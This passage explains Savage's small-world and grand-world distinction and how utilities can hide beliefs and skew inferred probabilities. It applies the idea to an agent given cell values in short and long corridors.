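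Savage calls the simple description a small world. The grand world is the full description, which covers everything that could matter to Jones for the rest of his life. A state of the small world is a set of grand-world states. A consequence in the small world, such as owning the convertible, is an act in the grand world because its results depend on further facts, so its utility is already an expected utility.

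Suppose owning the convertible has a utility of 10 for Jones if he gets his holiday and 2 if he doesn't, and he thinks both outcomes are equally likely. In the small world, owning it has a utility of 6. If his employer cancels the holiday, that utility falls to 2, although Jones's tastes haven't changed.

The four numbers in the short corridor may contain beliefs in the same way. Suppose the programmer valued cell 4 at 1 because it had a charger with probability 0.8, and reaching a cell without a charger was worth 0. Then reaching a charger was worth 1.25. An agent that knew this could value the long corridor's cells by estimating where the charger was. But the agent was given only the number 1, which could equally be a probability of 0.5 multiplied by a value of 2, or a sure value of 1 for standing at the right end.

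Bradley and Drechsler treat such broad consequences as another case in which converting uncertainty makes it more severe. If you describe a consequence vaguely enough to be sure of it, you may be unsure what it is worth. For instance, how bad it is to get soaked depends on how cold the rain is.

Savage wanted to know when a small world is a safe guide to decisions. He asked whether its probabilities and utilities would match those of the grand world, and found, to his mild surprise, that the utilities match automatically if the small world satisfies his axioms. The probabilities may not. Let *d* be the difference in grand-world utility between two prizes. Someone betting on an event *B* for these prizes acts as if its probability were

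Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × E(*d* | *B*) / E(*d*).

Suppose Jones can have a ticket that wins the convertible if he gets his holiday, or one that wins it if he doesn't. The convertible is worth 10 to him with the holiday and 2 without it, so the first ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who assumed the convertible was worth the same to Jones either way would conclude that he gave the holiday a probability of 5/6, when he gives it 1/2.

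The two probabilities agree if the difference between the prizes is worth the same, on average, whatever happens in the small world. Savage thought this was usually true of a lottery, since the numbers drawn from a drum affect a person's life only through the prizes. But he found no practical test of this that didn't require taking the grand world too seriously. He thought people were unlikely to be misled, but still advised caution. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. Joyce counts the theory's inability to handle small-world decisions among its main problems. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that people construct small worlds for a purpose, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy with gambling,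 which may be good or bad.

The corridor's length may affect what the right end is worth, so it is more like Jones's holiday than a lottery number. Treating "at the right end" as one fixed prize assumes that reaching it matters equally in both corridors, which the agent needs to justify. Suppose the corridors are equally likely, and reaching the right end instead of another cell is worth 1 in the short corridor and 0.5 in the long one. The agent would then bet like one that valued both ends equally but gave the long corridor a probability of 1/3. If the long corridor's right end were worth no more than its other cells, the agent would bet as though that corridor had probability 0.
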